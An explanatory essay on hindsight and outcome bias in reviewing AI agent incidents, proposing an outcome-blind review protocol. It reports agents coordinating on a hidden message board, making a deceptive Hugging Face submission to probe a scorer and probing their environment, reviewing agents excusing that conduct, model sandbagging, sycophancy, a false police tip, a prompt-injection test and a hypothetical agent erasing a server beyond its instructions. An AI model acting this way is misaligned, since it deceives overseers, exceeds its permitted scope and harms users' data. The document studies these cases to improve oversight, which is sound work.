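Some pressures pushed the investigation towards leniency. METR took no payment, but OpenAI commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and could remove any non-public information except a description of the report's scope and terms. The investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of what they wrote and redacted, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One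 reviewing agent described a deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. A second said that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. These reviewers were too forgiving even though they could see what had happened, whereas researchers who study hindsight mostly warn about reviewers who are too harsh after a bad outcome.

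### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The report drew partly on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it beforehand or check its claims. The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they could already generate the answers but feared the scorer would reject them. The outcome was the same on either account, so the investigators had to rely on the agents' messages and reasoning to judge the motive.

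OpenAI's report also describes some decisions that look worse now than they may have at the time. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI now says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

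A fair judgment of that advice depends on what the on-call staff knew. The report does not explain their reasoning or say how many similar alerts had proved harmless. Letting the test continue might have been defensible if they saw a hundred such alerts a month and all the others came to nothing, but it is harder to defend if this was the first time they had seen agents coordinating. The long table of events at the end of the report cannot settle the question. OpenAI compiled it after the attack and included only events that turned out to matter, so it looks like a series of obvious warnings.

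Different people at OpenAI also knew different things. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert knew about another. But according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that the board existed or what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July. A reviewer who assumes that everyone at OpenAI knew everything in the log would judge those leaders by information they did not have, and might fail to ask the more useful question of why it had not reached them.

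The conduct behind the incident was not especially rare, although OpenAI's description of the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" may be true of the outcome. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training records, it found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Most of those cases harmed nobody outside the company, and some of the behaviour had earned the model a reward.

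The report's best evidence about causes comes from comparing the tasks discussed on the message board with the test as a whole. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This strongly suggests that impossible or very difficult tasks drove agents to the board. OpenAI could not have worked that out from the attackers' transcripts alone, because it needed to know how common such tasks were in the whole test.

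OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It reached this conclusion by applying a new system to an incident it already understood. The experiments with radiologists showed that knowing where to look can increase false alarms as well as detections, so the claim would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many false alarms the system raises on ordinary tests.

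### A flattering model and a false police tip

In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the formal tests had looked good and early users had liked the model, but some expert testers had said before the release that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and concluded that the release had been the wrong call.

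The testers' unease looked decisive only in hindsight. To judge how much weight it deserved, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out well. A company can find this out by recording testers' impressions before each release and later comparing them with the results, including for successful releases. OpenAI also had a reason to criticise its decision that did not depend on hindsight: its release checks included no test for flattery, although the problem was already well known.

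Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models included a case with almost no consequences. During a test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

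The spam label is weak evidence about the model's conduct, because the model did not control what the police would do with the tip. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which fits the risk better than it fits the actual damage. A reviewer can judge the delay separately, without knowing about the spam label, because for two months Anthropic could not have told the police whether the tip was false.

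## Red-team debriefs, model evaluations and AI graders

In a red-team exercise, the outcome that might sway a reviewer is whether the attack worked. In an agent evaluation, it is whether the agent completed its task. When a developer ties safeguards to a test score, it is whether the score crossed a threshold.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose testers hide an instruction in a file, telling an agent to erase a backup server, and run the test 100 times on each of two models. The first model sends the command in 10 runs, and it works every time. The second sends it in 40 runs but gets the server's address wrong in 35 of them. The attack therefore succeeds in 10 per cent of runs against the first model and 5 per cent against the second. The second model obeyed the attacker four times as often but looks safer by this measure, and its next version may get the address right.

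A good result can also hide bad conduct. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem and notes that most research still scores only the final answer because checking every step is harder.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what AI graders miss when they are given only the result. These graders are language models that score another model's recorded behaviour. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handled 100 requests correctly. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs by inserting a single error into each. In one type of error, the agent refunded the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible, and sent the same final message as in the correct run.

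One grader read only the customer's request and the final message. Four types of error left that message unchanged, and the grader flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of them, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected any of the errors. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

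The step-by-step grader had its own weakness. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added a false promise to the final message, using one of four sentences. The grader caught one of the sentences every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A team that replaces a check of the result with a check of the conduct may therefore miss problems that the first check would have caught, so it needs both.

### Debriefs and blind audits

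The people who run an attack usually know whether it worked before the debrief begins. Under the ground rules for "blame-aware" debriefs, participants are asked to allow for this knowledge, but it isn't withheld from them. A team could first have the model's conduct rated by colleagues who weren't at the test and haven't been told the result.

An exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute shows how organisers can collect judgments before revealing the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A red team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed in some tests, and three were honest but had harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They submitted a report giving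 their evidence and the probability that each model was sandbagging, and a referee assessed it.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The organisers did not announce this result before the second phase, in which the team had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. This time it classified two correctly. If the organisers had announced the first result, nobody could have separated the effect of the new methods on the second report from the effect of the announcement.

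After the answers were revealed, both teams investigated together which methods might have worked. Taylor and colleagues warn that success at this stage is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. The same caution applies when someone in a red-team debrief points to a clue that everyone should have noticed, since only a report filed before the reveal shows whether anyone did.

The exercise was inspired by one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Taylor and colleagues added honest models designed to attract false accusations.

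In blind audits of this kind, unlike in outcome-blind review, the auditors have to discover the hidden fact, so the organisers can mark their answers right or wrong. There is no answer key for whether an agent was reckless. But organisers can use an audit to measure how often investigators see misconduct that isn't there, which outcome-blind reviewers may also do if they expect every case to contain a mistake.

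### Standards set before the score is known

Taylor and colleagues also decided in advance what would count as a win. The blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50 per cent. The evidence for each accusation had to score at least four out of seven for clarity. Without such a rule, a team that gave every model 70 per cent could have claimed afterwards that it had suspected the right ones.

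Developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger safety plans, so a change of standard after the score is known could affect whether safeguards are added. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves 20 of 100 tasks. The model solves 21, and staff then discover that two of the solved tasks were faulty. Removing those two is reasonable, but it lowers the score to 19, and staff might not have looked for faults if the first score had been 15. They could avoid the problem by checking all the tasks before the test, or by checking solved and unsolved tasks equally afterwards.

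*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example of a preregistered rule that changed a conclusion. Jhang preregistered a study of biases in language models, including the smallest effects that would matter and how to treat missing answers. One comparison, for a version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was statistically significant on the 89 items with complete answers. The rule required a second calculation that included the 90th item and assumed the worst about what was missing. This raised the p-value from 0.01 to 0.17, so the result was no longer significant. A researcher who had seen the first result could easily have argued that one incomplete item didn't matter.

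### AI graders that know the result

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a problem in AI graders that is close to outcome bias, called "fallacy oversight". A grader with this problem tends to ignore errors in the reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing an outcome-blind AI grader. The researchers collected 1,255 logs in which agents wrote software tests for known bugs. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes after the developers repair it. A grader with 32 billion parameters rated the quality of each agent's work from the log alone. It also rated the same logs with a note on whether the agent's test had run and whether it had failed on the faulty code. The researchers compared the ratings with whether the test responded correctly to the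 real repair, a final result that neither the agent nor the grader saw.

Given only the log, the grader rated a successful test above an unsuccessful one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the grader was also given the first result, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Showing the grader the developers' repair made no clear difference.

Knowing the first result made the ratings better predictors of the final one, but mostly because they repeated what the team already knew. Every successful test had run and failed on the faulty code. By the paper's counts, someone who ignored the log and checked only whether a test had done this would score about 75 per cent. Yan and colleagues therefore measured how much each set of ratings improved a prediction that already used the first result and the cost of the run. The blind ratings added 5.0 percentage points and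 the informed ones 5.6, so the grader's apparent gain from knowing the first result almost disappeared. A team that treated the informed rating as separate evidence would count the first result twice.

The blind ratings were most useful when the first result did not distinguish good work from bad. In 722 runs, the agent's test ran and failed, as it should have. Among these, 42 per cent of the tests in the higher-rated half later succeeded, compared with 17 per cent in the lower-rated half.

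However, hiding the result does not make a weak grader useful. The four smaller graders did not measurably improve the prediction. Even with the largest grader, most of the benefit came from simple counts, such as how many files an agent had read and how often it had run its test. All five graders were far less capable than the leading models of 2026, which might extract more information from a log.

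### When the right answer helps

Knowing the correct answer can help graders more when they are looking for the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together and failed to answer a question. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o then tried to identify them, with and without the correct answer to the question. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or narrowed it down by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake.

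| How GPT-4o read the log | How the system was built | Found the right agent (with / without the answer) | Found the right step (with / without the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Automatically | 54.3% / 51.1% | 12.5% / 13.5% |
| All at once | By hand | 55.2% / 53.4% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| One step at a time | Automatically | 35.2% / 26.0% | 25.5% / 15.3% |
| One step at a time | By hand | 34.5% / 32.8% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
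| Choosing halves | Automatically | 44.1% / 30.1% | 24.0% / 16.6% |
| Choosing halves | By hand | 51.7% / 36.2% | 6.9% / 6.9% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the answer helped in nine of the 12 comparisons, made no difference in one and coincided with slightly lower accuracy in two, although they write that it helped in every case. The largest gains were about 15 percentage points. Accuracy was poor overall, given that picking a step at random in the automatically built systems would have been right 19 per cent of the time.

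This is good evidence that a grader investigating causes should eventually see the answer, but it is weak evidence about how to judge conduct. Every run had failed and the grader was asked to explain why, so it was never blind to the outcome. The researchers also defined the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, so a reckless step that happened to do no damage would not count. The experts knew that each run had failed when they chose the responsible step, so a grader with the answer may agree with them partly because it shares their hindsight.

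### Hindsight in newer models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some models. Jhang's results suggest that several newer models handle one simple form of hindsight bias well. Jhang gave them short descriptions of 90 everyday situations and asked how likely each of two possible outcomes was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the models that one outcome had happened, then asked them to set it aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone.

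With the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the reported ending slightly less likely, on average, than they had without knowing it. Fischhoff's students still overrated the ending they were given after a similar instruction. The models may have overcorrected, but the study can't establish why their ratings fell. The instruction had the largest effect on Sonnet 5.5, whose estimates were 3.9 points higher without it.

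These were probability estimates for very short cases, so a model that passes this test might still show outcome bias when it rates an agent's work.

### Verdicts left in the file

A grader may also defer to someone else's conclusion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four graders that could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, an agent had to move a database. The grader confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and passed the run. When the researchers added a false note that an expert had already found some requirements unmet, the grader confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the run.

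Across five sets of tasks, notes of this kind overturned up to 40 per cent of a grader's correct verdicts. In 67 to 75 per cent of these reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the grader investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the log overturned about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets, graders were easier to persuade that good work had failed than that bad work had succeeded.

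The note reported a reviewer's opinion, not an outcome, but incident files often contain both. A case packet that omits the outcome, such as deleted records, may still bias the grader if it keeps a "critical" severity label or an earlier investigator's verdict. Giving the grader tools to check the facts is not enough, since Brown and colleagues' graders did check them.

A grader's explanation may not reveal its bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that labels giving an answer's date or source changed graders' preferences, but their written reasons rarely mentioned the dates. Similarly, the written feedback from the medical supervisors in Rotterdam did not reveal their bias.

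### Why a model is easier to blind than a person

An organisation can't make a human reviewer forget how a case ended, so it needs a different reviewer to get a blind opinion. With an AI grader, it can send the record with the ending removed to a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of the earlier conversation. Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems out of context relied on this lack of memory. An organisation can also measure how much the ending changed the grade in an individual case by giving the ending to one copy and withholding it from another.

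Telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for withholding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the models' answers with the blind answers of copies that had not seen the person's race or gender. Instructions to ignore these details reduced some of the differences between groups, but increased the average distance between GPT-4.1's answers and its blind answers by about 20 per cent. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided if it hadn't known the details increased that distance to 2.4 times the original. The study did not test outcomes, and Jhang's newer models followed a similar instruction much better, but using a fresh copy that has not seen the outcome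 avoids relying on such an instruction.

Someone still has to edit the outcome out of the record properly. When Christian and Mazor had the models write the blinded request themselves, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright but often left in a "he" or "she". In an incident log, a later timestamp or a reference to restored backups could reveal the outcome in the same way.

### What a fresh copy still knows

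A fresh copy has no memory of the conversation, but it keeps everything it learned in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. When told to use only knowledge from before 2023, the models kept 52 per cent of their advantage on events they already knew about. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had more recent training data than GPT-5.1, did better on questions from late 2024, but the two were about equally accurate on later events that neither could have known. This suggests that the models did better on known events not simply because those events were easier to predict.

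Models trained to reason at length kept more of the advantage, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned forbidden information. A grader trained on accounts of the Hugging Face attack would therefore not be blind to it, even if someone carefully edited the log. An evaluator could use a model whose training data ended before the incident, though such a model might be less capable.

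Hindsight can also enter through the text of the case. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined medical tests for AI models that draw on hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Models identified the diagnosis much more easily from these summaries than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. Some of the difference may come from the amount of detail, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Even so, removing the diagnosis from a summary does not restore the uncertainty the doctor faced, and removing the last line of an incident report would not restore the uncertainty an agent faced.

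A log can make an agent's task look easier than it was, even if it contains no hindsight. According to *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models were much better at picking out the decisive evidence from a complete medical case than at deciding which evidence to seek as the case unfolded. So if a grader spots the crucial line in a full log, that doesn't show that the agent could easily have known to look for it.

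A model could usefully check a case packet for hindsight before a reviewer sees it, but current models do this unreliably. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators marked passages in 50 news articles that could bias a reader, including ones that made an event seem predictable in retrospect. They found hindsight in 11 articles. Given ten worked examples, six leading models reported it in 7.5 articles on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 1.7 and scored 0.13 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators, while the other models scored between 0.42 and 0.62. Eleven articles are too few to rank the models with confidence. People found the task hard too, since the two annotators often disagreed about exactly which words conveyed hindsight.

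Finally, copies of a model tend to make the same errors. Mohammadi took a majority vote among three attempts by the same grader and found no measurable improvement over a single attempt. The vote caught 16 per cent of the false promises, and a single attempt caught 18 per cent. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, and a different model or a person is more likely to catch what they all missed.

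## How an outcome-blind review of AI incidents could be run and tested

No published protocol for outcome-blind review of AI incidents appears to exist. A design for one has to borrow from medicine, forensic science and scholarly publishing, and nobody has tested the combination. It could work as follows:

1. An organiser chooses cases by what the agent did, whatever followed, and adds some routine ones.
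2. An editor who will not rate the cases cuts each record at the decision point to make a case packet.
3. Reviewers separately rate the conduct and how foreseeable any harm was, and give their reasons.
4. The organiser reveals the outcome, and reviewers record any change to their ratings and why they made it.
5. Investigators then use the full record to judge causes, severity and remedies.

The closest practice to outcome-blind review in AI research comes from a test in which nobody could be hurt. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians independently rated 40 runs in which language models worked through medical tasks turn by turn. The clinicians saw what each model had seen and done, but not its name, its overall score or the hidden state of the task. Their ratings of overall quality agreed closely (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experienced reviewers can evidently judge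 an agent's steps without an official result. But these clinicians followed every turn, so they could see how a case was going, and a blind reviewer of an incident should not have that information.

### Choosing the cases

The organiser needs a rule that selects events by the agent's conduct rather than by the damage it caused. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of published incidents and tests, includes events in which an agent "produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator sanctioned". Because this criterion includes attempts, it covers the command sent to the dead server.

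Software can apply such a rule when the permitted scope is clear. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) scored agents for "probing", defined as acting outside the folder for their task, for example by opening other directories or attempting restricted actions. The scoring used only recorded actions, not guesses about intent. A language model that scored every task separately gave the same result as the rules 98.4 per cent of the time, and a human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample. Few workplace tasks have such a clear boundary, so a company would have to sort some borderline cases by hand.

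The organiser then adds routine cases, picked at random from runs that the rule did not select, to show how often reviewers find fault with routine runs. One of Mohammadi's AI graders flagged 84 per cent of the errors that spoiled a task's result, but it also flagged about 45 per cent of the matching correct runs, so it flagged the errors only 39 percentage points more often.

A set of 20 packets might contain five cases that ended in harm, five with similar conduct but no harm, and ten routine ones. Reviewers should know that the set includes routine cases, but not how many. Bad conduct would still be far more common in the set than in ordinary work, so a company whose staff already read agents' logs might do better to mix a few packets at a time into their usual reading, as the Dutch breast-screening study did with old scans.

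### Preparing the packets

The packet should contain the original log, because an editor who knows the outcome may unintentionally slant a summary. In every packet, the log must end after the action under review and before any reply to it. The editor should end some routine packets with ordinary deletions, because if only harmful cases ended with a delete command, reviewers would soon learn that the command indicated harm.

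The editor also removes the title, the severity label, later timestamps and any earlier investigator's verdict. A colleague who doesn't know the outcome then tries to guess it and explains which details suggested it. The editor corrects the packet and keeps a list of everything removed so that others can check it later.

This work requires technical expertise, and Ezell and colleagues list a shortage of it among the obstacles to investigating agent incidents. Someone also has to confirm that the log is genuine, because METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour.

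Cutting the record removes some causes of the incident. The organiser can recover those that involve other people's decisions by preparing several packets and presenting them in chronological order. For example, reviewers might rate an engineer's decision to let the agent reach other servers before they receive the log of what the agent did. They can consider causes that came after the last decision, such as a failed backup, only when they see the full record.

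A large incident may involve hundreds of decisions, and the organiser can't make a packet for each. Choosing the few that seem important in retrospect brings back some of the hindsight the method is meant to remove. Adding two or three decisions chosen at random would at least show whether reviewers judge the selected ones to be worse than the random ones.

### Rating the conduct

Reviewers work separately and answer the same core questions about every packet. How sound was the action, given what the agent had read? How likely was it to cause harm, and how severe could the harm have been? What should the agent have done instead, if anything?

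Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, advice for hospitals that review doctors' work, recommends adding questions specific to the case. A screener might ask whether a surgeon should have arranged a CT scan before operating. Such questions focus reviewers on the care, but a screener who knows the outcome can reveal it through them. In an AI review, "Should the agent have checked whether the server was live?" would reveal where the problem was. Someone who has read only the packet should write these questions, and reviewers should see them after answering the core ones.

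Reviewers may also disagree so much that their ratings are of little use. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same criteria to mark which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. There was no action that all three marked. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts testing the safety of AI for mental health agreed poorly about how severe the potential harm was, with a single-rater reliability of 0.186 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of their disagreement came from different clinical principles rather than carelessness.

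A company should test its rating scale on old cases, define each score in words, and have at least two people rate each packet. If the raters disagree about a principle, the report should explain both positions, because averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

AI graders could also give a blind rating of how dangerous an action was. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models scored cases on a severity scale based on agents' actions, and each matched the reference score more than 85 per cent of the time. But all three underrated every case in which a later step made an earlier harmful action worse, because they scored only the worst single action. A person should therefore check cases with several linked steps.

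Finally, reviewers say which ending they expect, how sure they are and whether they recognise the case. They may guess correctly even if the blinding worked, since someone who sees an agent send an erase command to an unfamiliar server can reasonably expect damage. The organiser should worry if a correct guess came from an editing slip or a news story, or if reviewers can tell which of two nearly identical packets ended badly.

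### After the outcome is known

The organiser locks the ratings before revealing the outcome and the full record. Reviewers may then revise a score, but the original stays on file beside the new one. A reviewer has good reason to change a conduct score after learning something new about what the agent had read, but not because of the size of the loss. A change based on a clue that was already in the packet is harder to judge, because the reviewer may have misread the log the first time or may now be giving the clue too much weight. The organiser can give the same packet to a new blind reviewer and see whether they notice the clue.

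The response team has to cut off the agent's access, save the logs, restore data and warn the people affected without waiting for a blind review. Because that team knows the outcome, different people should carry out the review, starting once the danger is under control. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full outside investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. A blind stage lasting a few days would therefore add little delay.

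The company owes a customer who has lost records an account of the loss, and a regulator may have set a deadline for one. The company can give this account during the blind stage and say that findings about the conduct will follow. Waiting to judge the conduct also makes the company less likely to have to withdraw much of a hasty verdict, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

A blind review could become a way to excuse the developer if the developer chose the cases or quoted only the lenient scores. Blind ratings could also miss a pattern across cases. If ten approvals each look defensible and all ten lead to losses, the developer's idea of a defensible approval is probably wrong. An outsider should choose the cases, and the developer should publish every rating alongside the harm that resulted.

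The developer should still follow up on an incident after a favourable blind rating. If capable reviewers read the log and didn't foresee the harm, the developer needs a safeguard that works when nobody foresees it. In a near miss, the developer's easiest excuse is that no harm occurred, and blinding removes that excuse.

### The deleted records, step by step

Suppose the company reviews the agent that erased a customer's records. The packet, shortened here, might look like this:

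| Time | Entry in the packet |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Instructions to the agent: delete test files more than 30 days old from this machine, and stay on this machine |
| 10:05 | The agent deletes 212 files. The disk is still 91 per cent full |
| 10:07 | The agent opens a settings file that contains a password for a server called records-02 |
| 10:08 | The agent writes that the other test files are probably on records-02 and that it has the password |
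| 10:09 | The agent uses the password to send records-02 a command to erase its storage |

The editor has held back the server's reply, the customer's complaint, the failed backup and the label "critical". The same packet would also work for the agent whose server was switched off, because its log was identical up to this point.

Two reviewers rate how sound the command was, from 1 (reckless) to 7 (fully sound). They also estimate the chance that the server held data somebody needed.

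| Judgment | Reviewer A, before / after disclosure | Reviewer B, before / after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the command | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Chance that the server held needed data | 30% / 30% | 25% / 70% |
| Reason for the first rating | The agent had an explicit instruction to stay on one machine | The agent guessed where the files were and did not check |
| Reason for any change | None | The name "records-02" should have been a warning |

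Reviewer B had already read the server's name when estimating 25 per cent, so the disclosure added nothing about what the agent knew. The organiser keeps B's first ratings as the blind result and publishes the later ones with the reason for the change. B would be right to lower the score if the full record showed that the agent had opened a list of active servers at 10:06 and the editor had left it out by mistake. The organiser should then send a corrected packet to new reviewers.

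Both blind scores are well below the middle of the scale, so the finding that the command was unsound doesn't depend on the lost records. It applies equally to the agent that reached the dead server. The investigators can now turn to the lost records, the failed backup and the password left in the file.

### Comparing blind with informed ratings

Reviewer B's change is only an anecdote. To measure the effect of knowing the outcome, a company could randomly assign reviewers to receive the packet with or without its ending. It should analyze harmful and harmless endings separately, because harmful endings may lower ratings while harmless ones raise them, and the two effects could cancel out in a combined average.

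The number of ratings depends on the size of the effect that the company wants to detect. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations is a sensible target, since it is close to the average in research on hindsight bias. The company also has to choose a significance level and the study's power. A significance level of 5 per cent means accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. Power of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The standard approximation is:

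ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the effect to 0.2 would quadruple the number to 392.

The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, but two ratings of the same packet are related because both reviewers are reacting to the same case. The second rating therefore adds less information than a rating of a new packet would. If each packet gets two ratings with a correlation of 0.4, the company has to multiply 98 by 1 + 0.4, which gives about 138 ratings per group, from 69 packets.

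A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, although studies vary widely. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) found a single-rater reliability of 0.272 when experienced diabetes clinicians rated the overall quality of answers to patients. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) found 0.57 for ratings of hearing consultations. These reliabilities are roughly the correlations to expect between two reviewers' ratings of the same cases.

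The company can save a good deal of work by using the same packets in both groups. If one blind and one informed reviewer rate each packet, the company can compare the two ratings directly, and differences between easy and hard cases no longer add noise.

| Correlation between ratings of the same packet | Ratings per group with two per packet and different packets in each group | Packets needed if each gets one blind and one informed rating |
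|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | About 125 | 72 |
| 0.40 | About 138 | 59 |
| 0.57 | About 154 | 43 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the shared design needs 118 ratings in total instead of 276. At 45 minutes each, that is about 89 hours of reviewers' time instead of 207. Both designs assume that no reviewer rates many packets. If each reviewer rated ten, a few harsh ones could sway the result, and the company would have to allow for that too.

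A difference between the groups would show that knowing the outcome changes ratings, but not which ratings are right. The company can get some independent evidence about the risk estimates by rerunning the agent in a simulation. If the agent goes on to send a destructive command in 40 of 100 reruns, an estimate of 35 per cent is better than one of 80 per cent. Reruns can test only estimates of what the agent would do next, not how likely a server was to be live or whether a decision was acceptable.

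The company could also compare the final ratings of reviewers who began blind with those of reviewers who knew the outcome from the start. If both groups end up equally harsh, the blind stage has produced a useful record but hasn't protected the final judgment from hindsight. The company would then have to give the blind ratings formal weight in its report.

### When one company has too few incidents

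Few companies have close to 59 harmful cases. TechFeed notes that the three incidents Anthropic reported in July came from six test runs. After a far larger search by the company, the total was only four.

Recruiting more reviewers only partly solves the problem. When the two groups rate different packets and the correlation is 0.4, each group needs at least 40 packets however many people rate each one, because more ratings of one case do not make that case more typical. If both groups rate the same packets, a company could manage with four incidents by having 15 blind and 15 informed reviewers rate each one. It would learn whether knowing the outcome affected ratings of those four incidents, but the result might not apply to others.

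Pooling cases from several companies would give a broader sample. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of agent-related events. Ninety-two were safety failures that no attacker had triggered, and 87 of those ended in harm. That is enough harmful cases for the shared design, but the five harmless failures are too few for a useful comparison, and public records rarely include a full log. A useful pool would need companies' private logs, including those of agents that misbehaved without causing damage.

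A second person checked every record in the registry but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues could not report how well two independent reviewers would have agreed. A new review can avoid this mistake by hiding the first reviewer's labels from the second.

Switching the endings is easier than pooling. The organiser writes a second plausible ending for each packet and randomly gives each informed reviewer one of the two, as researchers have done with medical cases. In the server case, the organiser need only change whether the machine was live or switched off. A company could then use its near misses to study reactions to harm. Reviewers should agree beforehand to receive endings that may be invented, and the organiser should tell them afterwards which were real. The organiser must keep the altered files out of real investigations, because a false account of a loss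 could easily end up in somebody's disciplinary record.

### Reconstruction as an alternative

Many safety researchers deal with hindsight bias without hiding the outcome from investigators. Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that investigators should reconstruct the situation as the people involved saw it, and work out why their actions made sense to them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST, a method with a similar aim. Investigators using CAST map the people and systems that were supposed to keep an operation safe. For each, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why it acted as it did.

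From this point of view, a conduct score is not much use, because a 2 out of 7 doesn't show why the agent treated a password as permission or why an engineer thought its access was safe. The engineer may have been handling 30 other requests that day under pressure from a manager. Investigators learn that from interviews, not logs, and they usually need to know what happened to decide whom to interview and what to ask.

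This argument is strong for people's decisions, and an investigation that stopped at blind ratings would be poor. The argument is weaker for an AI agent, because the log is fuller and investigators can rerun the model. Reconstruction also requires investigators who know the ending to set it aside, which people do badly when simply told to try. Recovering the context in detail may work better than a warning, because it gives investigators a specific task, but that needs testing.

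The two approaches can share most of their material, since a good packet reconstructs what the agent knew. An experiment could include a third group of reviewers who are told the outcome, given a timeline of what the agent had read at each step, and required to explain why the agent's action might have made sense. If their ratings matched those of the blind group, the company could stop hiding outcomes and work on improving the timelines instead.

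### Who could hold back the outcome

Staff at the company often know the outcome within hours, and anyone who worked on the emergency certainly does. They can still serve as witnesses by writing down what they knew, preferably before they discuss the case with colleagues, but other people have to do the blind ratings. The method suits less famous cases better, because there may be no suitable reviewers for an incident as widely reported as the attack on Hugging Face.

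Outside evaluators who now work within AI companies could organise these reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff were receiving employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Such standards could include rules for withholding outcomes from reviewers.

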